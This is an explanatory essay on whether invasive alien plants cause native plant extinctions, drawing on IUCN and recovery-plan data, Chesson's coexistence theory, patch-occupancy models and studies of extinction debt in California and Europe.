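Hawaii has plants at or near the fifth threshold, extinction in the wild. One is the ʻālula, or "cabbage on a stick", from Kauaʻi. Howzit Kohala (2026) reported in April that a botanist was preparing to change its Red List status to extinct in the wild, after drone surveys in 2020 failed to find the last known wild plant. People have saved seeds of *Silene perlmanii*, last seen on Oʻahu in 1997, but have never raised plants that reproduce on their own, according to Scientific American's *25 Possible New Extinctions*.

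A plant's extinction in the wild isn't in itself evidence that alien plants were involved. Another Hawaiian species, *Cyanea superba*, went extinct in the wild, and researchers have shown that introduced slugs contributed to its decline by eating it.

Downey and Richardson also looked at the population trends that IUCN assessors had recorded for threatened plants, and concluded that most plants threatened by alien plants are declining. Their breakdown of the 196 species for which assessors had named a specific alien plant as a threat supports a weaker claim.

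| Recorded trend | Species |
|---|---|
| Decreasing | 78 |
| Stable | 31 |
| Increasing | 6 |
| Unknown or left blank | 81 |

Of the 196 species, 78 (40%) were decreasing, or about two thirds of those with a known trend. Decreasing species were a majority only in the two most severe categories, Endangered and Critically Endangered. This is partly because shrinking numbers are one of the reasons IUCN puts a plant in those categories. Assessors described no threat other than alien plants for only 17 of the 196 species. In 286 cases outside the 196, they blamed alien plants without identifying them, often using a word such as "weeds".

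### Causes of decline in North America

*Where have all the flowers gone* (Prosser and Brain, 2024) reviews government recovery plans for 938 plants listed as threatened or endangered in the United States and 206 listed in Canada. It ranks the causes of each plant's decline by importance.

| Main cause of decline | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Non-native species | 407 | 40 |
| Habitat alteration (farming, logging, mining) | 240 | 70 |
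| Development (towns, roads, dams) | 217 | 46 |

Non-native species lead the American ranking by a wide margin, partly because Prosser and Brain split habitat destruction into two rows. The two rows add up to 457 plants, compared with 407 for non-native species. In Canada, the totals are 116 for habitat destruction and 40 for non-native species.

The category of non-native species includes grazing mammals, insects and slugs as well as plants. Nearly half of the American plants, 458, are in a federal region that includes Hawaii and Guam, and Prosser and Brain think this explains much of the gap between the two countries. In Hawaii, pigs, goats, cattle and deer have done severe damage to native plants. Some of the 407 plants must be victims mainly of competition, but the total doesn't show how many. Garlic mustard, a European herb, has contributed to the decline of American ginseng in the eastern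 woods, probably by competing with it.

Prosser and Brain acknowledge that some of the plans are decades old and that several don't rank the causes of decline, so they had to rank the causes themselves. Brain works for Syngenta, which makes pesticides. This is a reason for caution mainly about their separate finding that pesticides were a first or second cause of decline for only 12 American and two Canadian plants.

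### Whether the invader is to blame

An alien plant growing thickly where a native used to grow has not necessarily displaced it. Farmers may have cleared the land or overstocked it with cattle, killing the native and leaving bare soil for the invader. Ecologists call such an invader a "passenger" of environmental change rather than a "driver".

Doubts like this prompted the ecologists Jessica Gurevitch and Dianna Padilla to write *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?* (2004), the review in which they called claims about alien species and extinction not specific enough. They stressed that most endangered species face several threats at once, many of which make each other worse. Among plants, they argued, alien competitors mainly displace natives and change the makeup of communities, and rarely drive a species extinct.

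Miguel Clavero and Emili García-Berthou replied in 2005 after re-examining the recorded causes of extinction species by species. According to Peh and Bird, this raised the share of extinctions linked to invasive species from 2% to 25%. The reply was about animals, though, and left the argument about plants largely unchanged.

Blackburn and colleagues later found that alien species were the only recorded cause of 126 of the 300 plant and animal extinctions to which they had contributed. This is good evidence that some invaders are drivers, since one would expect other threats to be recorded beside alien species if they were mostly passengers. However, the evidence comes largely from predators. Peh and Bird used a stricter test and found that 51% of the species lost to alien species alone were molluscs, mostly because of the rosy wolfsnail, a carnivorous snail that people released on Pacific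 islands to control another snail.

Comparing alien plants with the natives around them gives better evidence about competition. Botany One's *Scientists find close relatives drive island plants extinct* (2023) describes an analysis of 1,407 pairs of native and invasive plants. On oceanic islands, natives were at greater risk of extinction when the invader was a close relative, as we would expect from competition if relatives need similar resources. The pattern didn't appear on continents. Despite the title, the analysis measured extinction risk, not extinctions, and relatives may also harm each other by hybridizing or sharing diseases.

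Removing the invader is the most direct test of whether it caused a native plant's decline. On Mauritius, weeding allowed several endangered plants to recover, including two presumed extinct that nobody had recorded for more than 50 years. On Tahiti, the number of native species rose at every site where people controlled the invasive tree *Miconia calvescens*. In New Zealand, biological control of mistflower, an invasive herb, reduced the danger to two threatened native plants.

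Other removals have been less successful, and one review found that natives didn't necessarily recover after weeding. Downey and Richardson object that most of the studies in that review only counted species, and that crews can harm native plants while clearing weeds. Even a successful removal shows only that the invader was suppressing the native at the time. Logging or goats may have made the plant rare first, as probably happened to many species on Mauritius, and the weeds may then have prevented the last few plants from replacing themselves.

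## Why natives can persist beside stronger competitors

Clearing an invader often lets native plants recover, as it did on Mauritius. The invader must have been suppressing them, yet they had survived beside it for years or decades. Under the competitive exclusion principle, such survival is unlikely when a single resource limits both the natives and the invader.

In *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000), the ecologist Peter Chesson set out his theory of when the weaker of two competitors can survive. The outcome depends on two quantities. The first, ρ (rho), is the overlap in what limits the two species. In the basic model it runs from 0, when they depend on entirely different things, to 1, when the same things limit both in the same proportions. The second, κ (kappa), is the overall competitive strength of each species, which Chesson calls its average fitness.

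Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, shows how to calculate κ and overlap for animals that eat several kinds of food. κ is the amount a species could harvest if every food were at its most plentiful, minus the amount it needs to replace itself, all divided by how sensitive its growth is to changes in the food supply. Overlap depends on how the species divide their feeding among the foods, so two species that divide it the same way have an overlap of 1 even if one eats twice as fast. For plants, light, water and nutrients take the place of food.

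Let κ₁ be the strength of the invader and κ₂ that of the native. The two coexist if

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

If ρ is 0.6, the two species can coexist only when the ratio of their strengths is between 0.6 and 1.67. An invader 1.4 times as strong as the native coexists with it, and one twice as strong excludes it.

The invader's advantage hurts the native only to the extent that the two depend on the same things, so the ratio is multiplied by the overlap. For the weaker invader, 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. Because this is below 1, each extra invader plant holds back other invaders more than it holds back natives, and the invader stops increasing before it eliminates the native. For the stronger invader, 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so it keeps increasing past the point at which the native starts to decline.

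The standard equations for two competing species, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s, give the number of natives left once both populations stop changing.

| Invader's strength relative to the native | Outcome when ρ = 0.6 | Native numbers, as a share of what it would have alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Invader cannot establish | 100% |
| 0.8 | Both persist | 81% |
| 1.4 | Both persist | 25% |
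| 2.0 | Native excluded | 0% |

An invader can therefore reduce a native's numbers by three quarters without eliminating it. At a ratio of 1.6, just inside the limit, the native would keep only about 6% of its numbers. A region with many such pairs would have many shrunken native populations and few extinctions, which is roughly what botanists have found.

### Whether a rare species can increase

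Ecologists test for coexistence by asking whether each species can increase when it is rare and the other is common. If an invader has filled a site and only a few native plants remain, the native population will grow if those plants leave, on average, more than one surviving descendant each. The invader must also be able to increase from low numbers on a site full of natives, or it will never establish.

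Rarity matters because it changes who a plant's neighbours are. A rare native has hardly any neighbours of its own kind, so nearly all the competition it faces comes from the invader. The invader, being common, competes mostly with itself. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the native's growth rate when rare is

*r* × (1 − *a*/*b*)

where *r* is its growth rate without any competitors, *a* is the harm that each invader plant does to the native's growth, and *b* is the harm that each invader plant does to the growth of other invaders. The native increases if *a* is smaller than *b*. The fraction *a*/*b* equals ρ × κ₁/κ₂, so this is the same condition as before, seen from the native's side.

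The effect of one plant on a competitor doesn't show whether the competitor will persist, because it leaves out how abundant the plant can become. *Competition and coexistence in plant communities* (Adler, Smull and colleagues 2018) illustrates this with an imaginary large plant and a small one. If the large plant is a native shrub and the small one an alien grass, each shrub cuts the shrub population's growth rate by 10% of its maximum, and each grass plant cuts it by only 2%. But each grass plant cuts the grass population's growth rate by only 1%, so the grass can build up to 100 plants. Together, those 100 plants cut the shrub population's growth rate by 200% of its maximum, and the shrub dies out.

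### What lowers the overlap

MacDougall, Gilbert and Levine (2009), in *Plant invasions and the niche*, applied Chesson's theory to alien plants. They stress that a difference between two species lowers their niche overlap only if it gives each of them an advantage when rare. Rooting depth does this because a deep-rooted plant among shallow-rooted neighbours has the deep water to itself when rare, but must share it with its own species as it becomes common.

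A trait that reduces competition for one resource can make a plant a stronger competitor for another. Nitrogen-fixing plants get nitrogen from the air, with the help of bacteria in their roots, while most other plants depend on nitrogen in the soil. This difference should reduce competition for nitrogen, but nitrogen-fixing invaders have often changed native communities drastically. MacDougall and colleagues explain that the extra nitrogen lets these invaders grow large and shade their neighbours.

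Differences in soil can help a native persist beside a stronger competitor. On a hillside with wet hollows and stony ridges, the native may grow better in one spot and the alien in another. Plants also alter the soil they grow in. Root diseases that attack one species build up where that species is common, so its seedlings do worse there than those of other species.

Specialized insects and fungi above ground have a similar effect, because they find their host more easily where it grows densely. An enemy that attacked only the invader would harm it more as it spread, leaving room for natives. But many alien plants left such enemies behind when people moved them. MacDougall and colleagues class that escape as a gain in strength, because it helps the invader whether it is rare or common.

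Two plants that grow in different seasons use different supplies of light and water, which can help them coexist. Differences between years can also help. Chesson describes a model in which two species coexist only because conditions fluctuate, and each repeatedly falls to low numbers and recovers. Wet years might suit a native and dry years an alien. When the native is rare, it meets few competitors in a wet year and multiplies quickly. When it is common, its own plants compete with one another in wet years, so its numbers grow more slowly.

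A native that increases only in occasional good years can persist only if it has some way of surviving the bad ones, such as long-lived adults or seeds that last in the soil. If its seeds triple in a good year and 80% survive each bad year, one good year in five is enough, because the number of seeds rises by about 23% over the five years. If only half survived each bad year, the number would fall by more than 80%.

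### Measuring overlap

To estimate overlap among plants, Adler and colleagues screened more than 5,400 publications on plant competition. Only 39 studies had measured plants' effects on their own and other species in a form suited to the theory. The average overlap, from 136 estimates, was 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.42). At 0.21, a competitor would have to be almost five times as strong as its neighbour to exclude it. Two reviews from the early 1990s, which had far fewer suitable experiments, had found no sign that plants compete more strongly with their own species than with others.

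An average of 0.21 is encouraging for native plants, but about 23% of the individual estimates were 1 or higher, and at those values no ratio of strengths allows stable coexistence. At lower values, coexistence depends on that ratio, and the review did not estimate strengths. It therefore shows that the range of ratios allowing two plants to coexist is usually wide, but not how many pairs fall within it.

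Overlap was lower in studies that observed existing vegetation than in experiments that changed the density of competitors, where it averaged 0.37. A separate experiment on 97 pairs of Californian annual plants found an average overlap of 0.85. At that average, a competitive advantage of only 18% would be enough for exclusion. Adding those pairs to the review would have raised its overall average only to 0.24, because its averaging method limits the weight of any one study.

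Adler and colleagues suggest that the observational figures may partly reflect past competition. In old, undisturbed vegetation, species that could not live together have had time to eliminate each other locally, leaving compatible pairs. Natives and recently arrived alien plants have not been through that process, so their overlap could well be higher than the review's average. Adler and colleagues say that one might expect stronger competition after new species colonize.

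Most of the estimates are for locally common species, whereas the natives in most danger are usually rare. There is little evidence on rare species, but one study that Adler and colleagues cite found that rare but persistent ones were even less sensitive to competition from other species than common ones were.

Another way to check such estimates is to remove a competitor and see whether its neighbours respond as predicted. Adler (2018), in *Weak interspecific interactions in a sagebrush steppe*, removed either all the perennial grasses or the dominant shrub from a community where an earlier model had found surprisingly weak competition among the four dominant species. The experimental results conflicted with the observations behind the model, which is a reason to treat estimates based on observation alone as rough.

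### Natives and aliens tested together

MacDougall and colleagues report a California experiment that tested whether native and alien grasses could each increase when rare. Alien grasses increased in plots where natives were dominant, and native grasses increased where aliens were dominant. Each could therefore recover from low numbers in the presence of the other, although alien grasses have taken over much of the state's grassland. The result suggests that natives there need seed, or relief from some other pressure, more than they need the aliens removed.

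Another field experiment measured both overlap and competitive strength. Ecologists in California assembled communities of native annual plants and added aliens that grew earlier in the season than the natives, at the same time, or later. Growing at different times reduced the overlap, which should have helped natives and aliens coexist. But timing was more closely linked to competitive strength, and later-growing plants were stronger. Timing therefore mostly determined which group won, with late aliens outcompeting earlier natives and natives outcompeting early aliens.

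MacDougall and colleagues also note that most alien plants that establish remain sparse and do little harm. They infer that overlap is typically low enough for natives and aliens to coexist. The inference is reasonable, but a plant that has been in a country for only 50 years may be sparse because it is still spreading.

### Davis's argument

In *Biotic Globalization*, the ecologist Mark Davis (2003) considered two explanations for why introduced competitors had caused so few extinctions. Extinction through competition might take longer, or introduced species might be much more dangerous to the species they eat or infect than to those at the same level of the food chain. He judged that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, either globally or in most communities.

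According to the fluctuating resource availability hypothesis, a plant community becomes easier to invade when some of its light, water or nutrients go unused, for instance after a fire or a very wet season. A newcomer that establishes itself using this surplus does not have to take resources from the resident plants.

The unified neutral theory, which the ecologist Stephen Hubbell set out in a 2001 book, treats every individual as equal, whatever its species. In Chesson's terms, all species have the same average fitness (κ) and every pair has a niche overlap of 1. No species has an advantage, so numbers drift up and down by chance. Species occasionally die out this way, and others evolve or arrive from elsewhere.

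Chance alone takes a long time to eliminate a common species. If 10,000 plants each leave one descendant on average, with ordinary random variation, the population typically changes by about 100 plants, or 1%, in a generation, and is as likely to rise as to fall. An alien that joined a community of equal competitors would be one more equal competitor, and it could not displace a common native within a few centuries.

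Neutral theory is weak support for this argument because it assumes that no species is a stronger competitor than another, which rules out from the start that a stronger invader could eliminate a native. Kudzu and the saplings beneath it are plainly not equal competitors. Chesson grants that neutral models have reproduced some real patterns, such as the proportions of common and rare species, but adds that many of their other predictions have failed. The models also don't predict which species a change in the environment will harm, which conservationists need to know.

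Measurements since 2003 are evidence against the neutral theory but not against Davis's conclusion. If average overlap is anywhere near 0.21, most plants persist beside each other because they differ, and both will often survive even when one is the stronger competitor. These differences support his view better than competitive equality does. Some invaders will still be strong enough, and similar enough to a native, to exclude it.

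Drift is also a much greater risk to small populations. A population of 50 plants typically changes by about 7 plants, or 14%, in a generation by chance. An endemic species on a small island may have no more than 50 plants.

### How fast the weaker species disappears

Davis's other explanation, that competition takes longer to cause extinction, needs no special assumptions. A native that cannot increase when rare will eventually die out, but the time this takes depends on how fast it declines. A population that shrinks by a constant fraction *d* each year halves every 0.693/*d* years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A rare native shrinking 0.5% a year therefore halves in about 139 years, and one shrinking 5% a year halves in about 14.

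A fairly small difference in strength between invaders can separate those two cases. If a native would grow 25% a year without competitors and its overlap with the invader is 0.6, the limit is 1.67. An invader 1.7 times as strong as the native is barely over that limit. Strength times overlap is 1.02, so the native shrinks at 2% of its potential growth rate, or 0.5% a year. An invader twice as strong as the native is less than a fifth stronger than the first. It raises the product to 1.2, and the native shrinks 5% a year, ten times as fast.

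A population of 10,000 plants that shrank 5% a year would be down to about one plant after 180 years. At 0.5% a year, it would still have about 4,100. Botanists would have trouble noticing the slower decline, because the population would lose about 10% over 20 years of monitoring, and a run of dry summers could easily cause or hide a loss of that size.

Exclusion can be slow even when the invader is far stronger. Chesson calls anything that makes species limit themselves more than each other a stabilizing mechanism, and anything that brings their strengths closer together an equalizing mechanism. He noted in 2000 that stabilizing mechanisms may be too weak to make coexistence permanent. Even then, they slow exclusion. If an invader 1.7 times as strong as the native overlapped with it completely, the native would shrink 17.5% a year and halve in about four years. With an overlap of 0.6, it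 would shrink 0.5% a year and take 139 years to halve. A close match in strength has the same effect, since an invader with complete overlap and an advantage of only 2% would also reduce the native by 0.5% a year.

These figures assume that the invader already fills the site and that conditions stay the same. An invader that is still spreading does less harm at first, so the decline takes longer. Once only a few dozen plants remain, the steady rate no longer applies, because a single drought or landslide can kill them all.

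### Where the theory predicts exclusion

According to MacDougall and colleagues, the most damaging invaders should be those that need the same resources as the natives and are much better at getting them. Some alien animals fit that description and have eliminated native competitors over large areas. Plants can do the same where a single resource, such as light under a dense canopy, limits everything that grows there.

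Studies of plant relatedness give some support to the idea that competitive strength matters more than niche difference. In New Zealand, introduced plants with close relatives in the native flora were more likely to naturalize, perhaps because they were already suited to the climate. In California, alien grasses with no close relatives among the natives were more likely to become serious weeds. MacDougall and colleagues attribute those weeds to competitive strength, since low niche overlap alone can't explain heavy damage. But relatedness is a crude guide to both strength and overlap. In the analysis of island plants, natives were at greater risk from their close relatives, which suggests that overlap mattered more.

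When each species harms the other more than it harms itself, their niche overlap exceeds 1. If the two are also similar in competitive strength, whichever fills the site first keeps the other out. Natives could hold a hillside against such an invader for centuries, then lose it permanently after one fire or one season of overgrazing. The first species to establish can also keep the other out when plants help their own species and harm their competitors, but Adler and colleagues found few such cases, most of them in greenhouses.

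Chesson's condition covers two species at a time, but an island native may face dozens of aliens. Together, they can exclude a native that could live with any one of them. Suppose that two invaders are each 1.4 times as strong as the native and each overlaps with it by 0.6. Either alone would reduce the native to a quarter of its former numbers. If the invaders also compete with each other and each settles at 70% of the density it would reach alone, their combined pressure on the native is 2 × 0.84 × 0.7, or about 1.18. The native dies out because this is above 1. Interactions in which one species changes how two others affect each other could help or harm the native, but ecologists have little evidence on how common they are.

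The equations also assume that a population can recover however small it gets. A native reduced to 6% of its original numbers still counts as coexisting. If it started with 800 plants, 48 would remain, and chance events could wipe them out.

Measurements from small plots can overpredict exclusion. The one-year experiments on Californian annuals predicted exclusion for many pairs of species that appear to live together at the same site. The researchers attributed this to scale, since a small plot watched for a single year contains little of the variation in soil and weather that may keep the species together. The overlap between two species always depends on the area and period considered. MacDougall and colleagues note that one abandoned field in a forest adds variety to the landscape and makes coexistence easier, whereas fertilizer drifting over the whole region may favour the invader everywhere.

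Finally, the theory assumes an area large enough that seeds arriving from outside do not matter. In a single meadow, they may matter more than anything else. Carr, Hooper and Dukes (2019), in *Long-term propagule pressure overwhelms initial community determination of invader success*, studied yellow starthistle, a damaging invader, in experimental grasslands in California. The number of starthistle seeds arriving best predicted its abundance. The diversity of the resident plants, how much they differed from the starthistle, and disturbance by gophers had no significant effect on its success. Incoming seed can also replenish a native population that would otherwise die out, so a native's survival at one site may depend on the network of habitat patches around it.

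## How a species can be committed to extinction for centuries

A native plant that dies out in one patch of habitat can return if seed arrives from another. Ecologists call local populations linked in this way a metapopulation. A metapopulation lasts as long as seeds found new populations at least as fast as old ones die out. An invader that takes over some of the patches can cause losses to outpace new populations, and the native then declines across the whole landscape even though its remaining patches are as suitable as ever. This decline can take centuries, on top of the time a stronger competitor may need to eliminate a native from a single site.

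In 1994 the American ecologist David Tilman and three colleagues named this delay "extinction debt" in *Habitat Destruction and the Extinction Debt*, a short article about land clearing rather than weeds. Their definition, which *Multiscale Threats Shape the Occurrence Dynamics of a Threatened Aquatic Salamander* repeats, covers species that remain for a time in habitat that can no longer support them. The salamander study adds that such debts are most common in large, rare, long-lived species that colonize slowly and live in one small area and one kind of habitat. Many island plants have most of these traits.

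### The patch model

Tilman's group extended a model by the ecologist Richard Levins. It treats a landscape as a very large number of identical patches, each of which either holds a population of the native or doesn't. Let *p* be the share of patches that the native occupies, *c* the rate at which each population founds new ones, *e* the rate at which local populations die out, and *D* the share of patches lost to the invader. Then

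d*p*/d*t* = *c* × *p* × (1 − *D* − *p*) − *e* × *p*

The first term represents new populations and the second represents losses. The bracket is the share of patches with neither the invader nor the native, since seed that lands elsewhere does not start a new population.

Taking *p* outside gives *p* × [*c* × (1 − *D* − *p*) − *e*]. When the native has become rare, *p* is close to zero and the square bracket is close to *c* × (1 − *D*) − *e*. The native can recover from rarity only if that number is positive, which means

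1 − *D* > *e*/*c*

If the condition holds, occupancy settles at 1 − *D* − *e*/*c*. If it fails, occupancy falls to zero from any starting point.

Without an invader, the native settles at 1 − *e*/*c*, so *e*/*c* is the share of patches it leaves empty. The native persists only if the invader leaves more than that share free. A plant that used to fill nearly every patch can therefore survive losing most of them, but one that was already missing from many suitable patches, because its seeds had trouble reaching them, is much more vulnerable.

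Suppose that *c* is 0.1 a year and *e* is 0.04 a year. A local population then lasts 25 years on average, and in an otherwise empty landscape it would found 2.5 new ones in that time. Before the invasion, the native occupies 60% of the patches. The invader then takes 65% of all patches, occupied and empty alike, so *D* is 0.65 and the native is left in 60% of the remaining 35%, or 21% of the total. The native can no longer persist, although a botanist would find it in most of the remaining habitat and might well call it secure. It needs 40% of the patches to be available, and with only 35% left, each population founds at most 2.5 × 0.35, or about 0.88, successors.

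With these numbers the equation has an exact solution, 1/*p* = 24.76 × exp(0.005*t*) − 20, where *t* is in years. Occupancy falls to about 4.8% after 100 years and 1.1% after 300, and reaches one patch in 1,000 after about 740 years.

In theory, the debt is easy to cancel. Freeing slightly more than 5% of all patches, or about one invaded patch in 13, brings *D* below 0.60 and satisfies the condition. The table compares the native's occupancy if nobody acts with its occupancy if people free some patches immediately, before the native has spread into them.

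| Years after invasion | Invader keeps 65% of patches | Invader keeps 59% | Invader keeps 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 7.2% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 1.1% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| 740 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 10.0% |

Freeing 6% of the patches barely saves the native, whose occupancy eventually settles at 1%. After a century, the native looks much the same whether it will persist or go extinct. Raising its colonization rate by slightly more than 14% or cutting its local extinction rate by slightly more than 12.5% would also save it.

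The smooth curve leaves out some risks. It assumes an unlimited number of patches, but in a landscape of only 100, the same native species would be down to a single population after about 315 years. A few populations can also die out together in one bad season. In simulations in *Landscape fragmentation overturns classical metapopulation thinking*, where good and bad years affected every patch at once, species died out sooner when the differences between years were larger.

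Real patches also differ in size, and seeds reach near ones more easily than far ones. The ecologists Ilkka Hanski and Otso Ovaskainen extended Levins's model to such landscapes, as *Metapopulation Persistence in Random Fragmented Landscapes* explains, by treating each landscape as a network in which every patch has its own value and the strength of each link depends on distance. Two landscapes with the same area of habitat can then have different outcomes if the patches are close together in one and scattered in the other.

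### A Californian grassland

*Plant invasions and extinction debts* (2013) is the best-known attempt to estimate an extinction debt caused by invasive plants. Benjamin Gilbert and Jonathan Levine worked in a California reserve on serpentine soil, which is rich in magnesium, poor in calcium and hard for many plants to tolerate. European grasses have taken over the deeper, more fertile ground there, and much of the remaining native diversity is in small areas of poor soil where the grasses grow badly.

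These refuges are often rocky hummocks. *Distribution of plants in a California serpentine grassland* surveyed 16 of them at the Sedgwick Reserve and found that their soils were shallower and sandier than those of the surrounding grassland. Of the 27 most common plant species, eight were specialists of the hummocks, seven of their edges and eight of the surrounding grassland, while four were generalists. Both the hummock and the grassland specialists included natives, so some native species live in the invaded grassland.

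Gilbert and Levine wanted to know whether the refuges could support native plants indefinitely. Measuring how often populations die out and how often new ones form would take far too long, so they ran experiments on competition, seed production and dispersal in the reserve and used the results in a model to calculate both rates across the landscape.

Gilbert and Levine reported their early results in a 2010 conference abstract in *Transforming Landscapes*. Good habitat produced up to three times as much seed as poor habitat, and it was also the most heavily invaded. Suppose half of a landscape is good habitat and produces three times as much seed as the poor half. If the grasses take only the good half, the native loses half its area but three quarters of its seed.

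The second result concerned the ground between refuges. Before the invasion, natives also grew there in sink populations, which die out unless seed keeps arriving. These plants still produced some seed, and they grew closer to the next refuge than their parents had. The 2010 estimate was that losing these populations had cut colonization rates by up to 90% for some species.

Based on these findings, the 2013 paper described two ways the grasses endanger natives. Smaller refuges produce less seed and lose their populations more often. The invaded ground between them also lets fewer seeds through, so a refuge that loses its population is less likely to regain it. In the patch model, the invader raises *e* and lowers *c* as well as increasing *D*. Gilbert and Levine concluded that the invasion had made native metapopulations much less likely to persist. Even where extinction was inevitable in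 the model, it could take hundreds of years.

In the patch model, if colonization stopped and local populations lasted 25 years on average, the native in the example would fall from 21% of patches to one in 1,000 in about 134 years. A delay of several centuries therefore requires either some continuing colonization or populations that last much longer. If populations lasted 100 years on average, the same decline without colonization would take about 535 years. Seeds that survive in the soil could help a population of annual plants last that long, but smaller refuges would shorten its life.

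*Competition, seed limitation, disturbance, and reestablishment* reports a five-year experiment that combined sowing, burning and mowing in the same kind of grassland. Without sowing, neither burning nor mowing affected the abundance or richness of natives. A single sowing made native annual wildflowers more abundant even among dense alien plants. Many natives were therefore missing from fertile ground partly because their seeds did not reach it, which agrees with Gilbert and Levine on the importance of dispersal. The experiment also suggests that invaded ground isn't always lost to natives. If so, natives have more usable habitat than they would in a model that treats invaded ground as lost.

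The projected times are rough for other reasons. Nobody watched a native metapopulation in the reserve die out, and the estimates depend on rates the researchers inferred. Seed production and movement vary from year to year, and a rare long-distance journey, perhaps in mud on a deer's hoof, can matter far more than the average distance. An extinction debt is also defined by conditions already in place, so the forecast no longer holds if the grasses spread further, retreat or catch a new disease.

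According to *Invading species can extinguish native plants*, the University of Toronto's press release about the study, exotic plants "will likely eliminate native plants growing in the wild". The abstract of *Plant invasions and extinction debts* makes a narrower claim about native persistence in one landscape, but it also concludes that many invasions around the world are too recent to show their full effects. In the release, Gilbert said that the work could identify where to create new habitat, too poor for the invaders, to act as bridges between existing refuges. A few well-placed bridges might do more for colonization than a larger clearing at the edge of the network of refuges.

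### Debts after habitat loss and warming

Researchers have looked for extinction debts more often after habitat destruction than after invasions. They usually test whether the number of species in a patch matches its present surroundings or its past ones. If a small meadow has as many species as expected for the large meadow it used to be, some of them will probably die out there.

Krauss, Bommarco and colleagues applied this method to 147 grassland remnants in Estonia, Finland, Germany, Spain and Sweden (*Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels*, 2010). They compared aerial photographs, mostly from the 1950s and 1960s, with others taken between 1999 and 2007. Over that time, patches lost on average 18 to 80% of their area, depending on the country. Surveyors then counted 404 plant species and 76 butterfly species that depend on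 such grassland.

Past patch area was the best predictor of the number of specialist plants. It scored 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the data support each predictor, while the present area of the patch and the past and present areas of grassland around it all scored between 0.54 and 0.58. For butterflies, present patch area scored nearly 1 and past area only 0.31. Krauss and colleagues inferred that most butterflies that were going to disappear had done so in the roughly 40 years between photographs, while long-lived plants still survived.

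We would expect that contrast if long-lived species die out more slowly, but the evidence for the plants is more limited than it first appears. When the researchers analysed each country separately, only Germany showed even a weak sign of a debt. They attributed this to the smaller samples and the close correlation between past and present area. That is plausible, but the result then depends on pooling four kinds of grassland from five countries. An old, large meadow may also differ from a newer, small one in other ways, such as its soil or how long farmers have grazed it.

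In the Swiss canton of Zürich, people have drained or dug up more than 90% of the wetlands since 1850. For *Evidence for a possible extinction debt in Swiss wetland specialist plants* (2020), Jamin, Peintinger and colleagues surveyed 55 of the remaining wetlands. They used the relationship between area and number of species in the 27 that had kept at least half their area to predict the number of species in the other 28, which had kept only 18% on average. These 28 had more long-lived specialist plants than predicted, but no surplus of mosses and their relatives. Jamin and colleagues describe the plant surplus as only a possible extinction debt.

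Plants high on a mountain may also survive for decades in places that climate warming has made too warm for them. Rumpf, Hülber and colleagues (2019), in *Extinction debts and colonization credits of non-forest plants in the European Alps*, compared pre-1970 surveys of 1,576 plots with new surveys of the same plots in 2014 and 2015. They modelled which plots should have become unsuitable for each of 135 plant species and counted how often the species was still there. About 60% of the species (the paper also gives 66%) survived in at least some plots where the model predicted they should have disappeared.

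These debts were fairly small. On average, about 10% of the expected local extinctions had not yet happened. Plants with traits that help them persist did not have larger debts than others, which surprised the researchers. A plant may also survive where a model predicts its absence because the model is wrong about what the plant can tolerate. The analysis covered only common species, 135 of the 759 in the surveys, and Rumpf and colleagues think that leaving out the rare ones probably made the debt look smaller than it is.

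The three studies support the general idea that plants can outlast the conditions that allowed them to establish, but they are weaker evidence that invaders have created large extinction debts. A ploughed meadow has no wild orchids left to produce seed, whereas an invaded one may still have some native plants. The damage from ploughing is usually over when the ploughing stops, so researchers can measure past and present habitat area from photographs. An invader keeps spreading, and its effect depends on how densely it grows and what else grows there. It can also reduce the quality of the remaining habitat without changing its area, which a method that compares areas would miss. Walker and Gilbert (2022) warn that changes other than habitat loss may cause less visible losses of species, so debts from invasion could be larger or smaller than those from habitat loss.

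The European studies also cover a smaller scale, the disappearance of species from single meadows, wetlands and mountain plots. A plant can have an extinction debt in a hundred Swiss wetlands and be in no danger of global extinction if it is common in Poland.

### Whether a debt can excuse any absence of evidence

Downey and Richardson's review found no native plant that alien plants alone had driven extinct, but they expect a major extinction debt. Scientific American's *How Invasive Species (Slowly) Push Plants Toward Extinction* quotes Richardson as explaining that plant invasions "have not been around long enough" to show clear extinctions. In Stellenbosch University's *Alien plant invasions as a threat to native plant species*, he said that probably hundreds of native species survive only as the "living dead".

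A sceptic can object that no result could count against an extinction debt with no predicted date. Its proponents can blame the invaders for any extinctions that occur and, if none occur, say that they are still to come. Someone who believed in 1900 that alien plants would ruin New Zealand's flora could have said the same thing every year since.

The objection is right about the shortage of extinctions so far. We would expect few extinctions by now whether natives can coexist with invaders indefinitely or most natives are doomed but will take 500 years to disappear, so the shortage isn't evidence for an extinction debt over coexistence. The forecast that Sax and Gaines drew from their extinction limit has the same weakness, since it also puts the losses in the future. Downey and Richardson themselves note that some invaders become less harmful with time, in which case some of the extinctions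 expected from a debt may never happen.

The two views differ about what happens before the last plant dies. In the worked example, extinction takes centuries, but the native loses half its populations in the first 35 years. In a landscape of 1,000 patches, about 75 populations would die out in the first ten years and only about 31 would form. A botanist who revisited the patches would almost certainly notice the decline. If occupancy instead stayed level for decades after an invasion, the species would not be in extinction debt, or at least not at the rates in this example.

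That test works best soon after an invasion. After a century, the same landscape would lose about 18 populations in a decade and gain about 14, and chance alone could produce such a gap. Much of California's grassland was invaded more than a century ago, so botanists there would need old records of which refuges held which species, like the pre-1970 surveys the Alpine researchers used. Species whose populations turn over very slowly are also hard to test. If both *c* and *e* were a tenth as large, the native would take 350 years to lose half its populations.

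Finding a plant in a refuge does not prove that its population can last. *Sink populations decouple species occupancy and persistence across a productivity gradient* compared where four Californian annuals grew with how well transplants of the same species persisted there, both among their usual neighbours and with fewer neighbours. Occupancy did not match persistence, because some occupied sites were sinks, where a population cannot sustain itself without seed from elsewhere. Such transplants show whether a population is replacing itself now, so researchers need not wait centuries to find out. Repeating them in refuges of different sizes would also test Gilbert and Levine's claim that shrinking refuges endangers natives.

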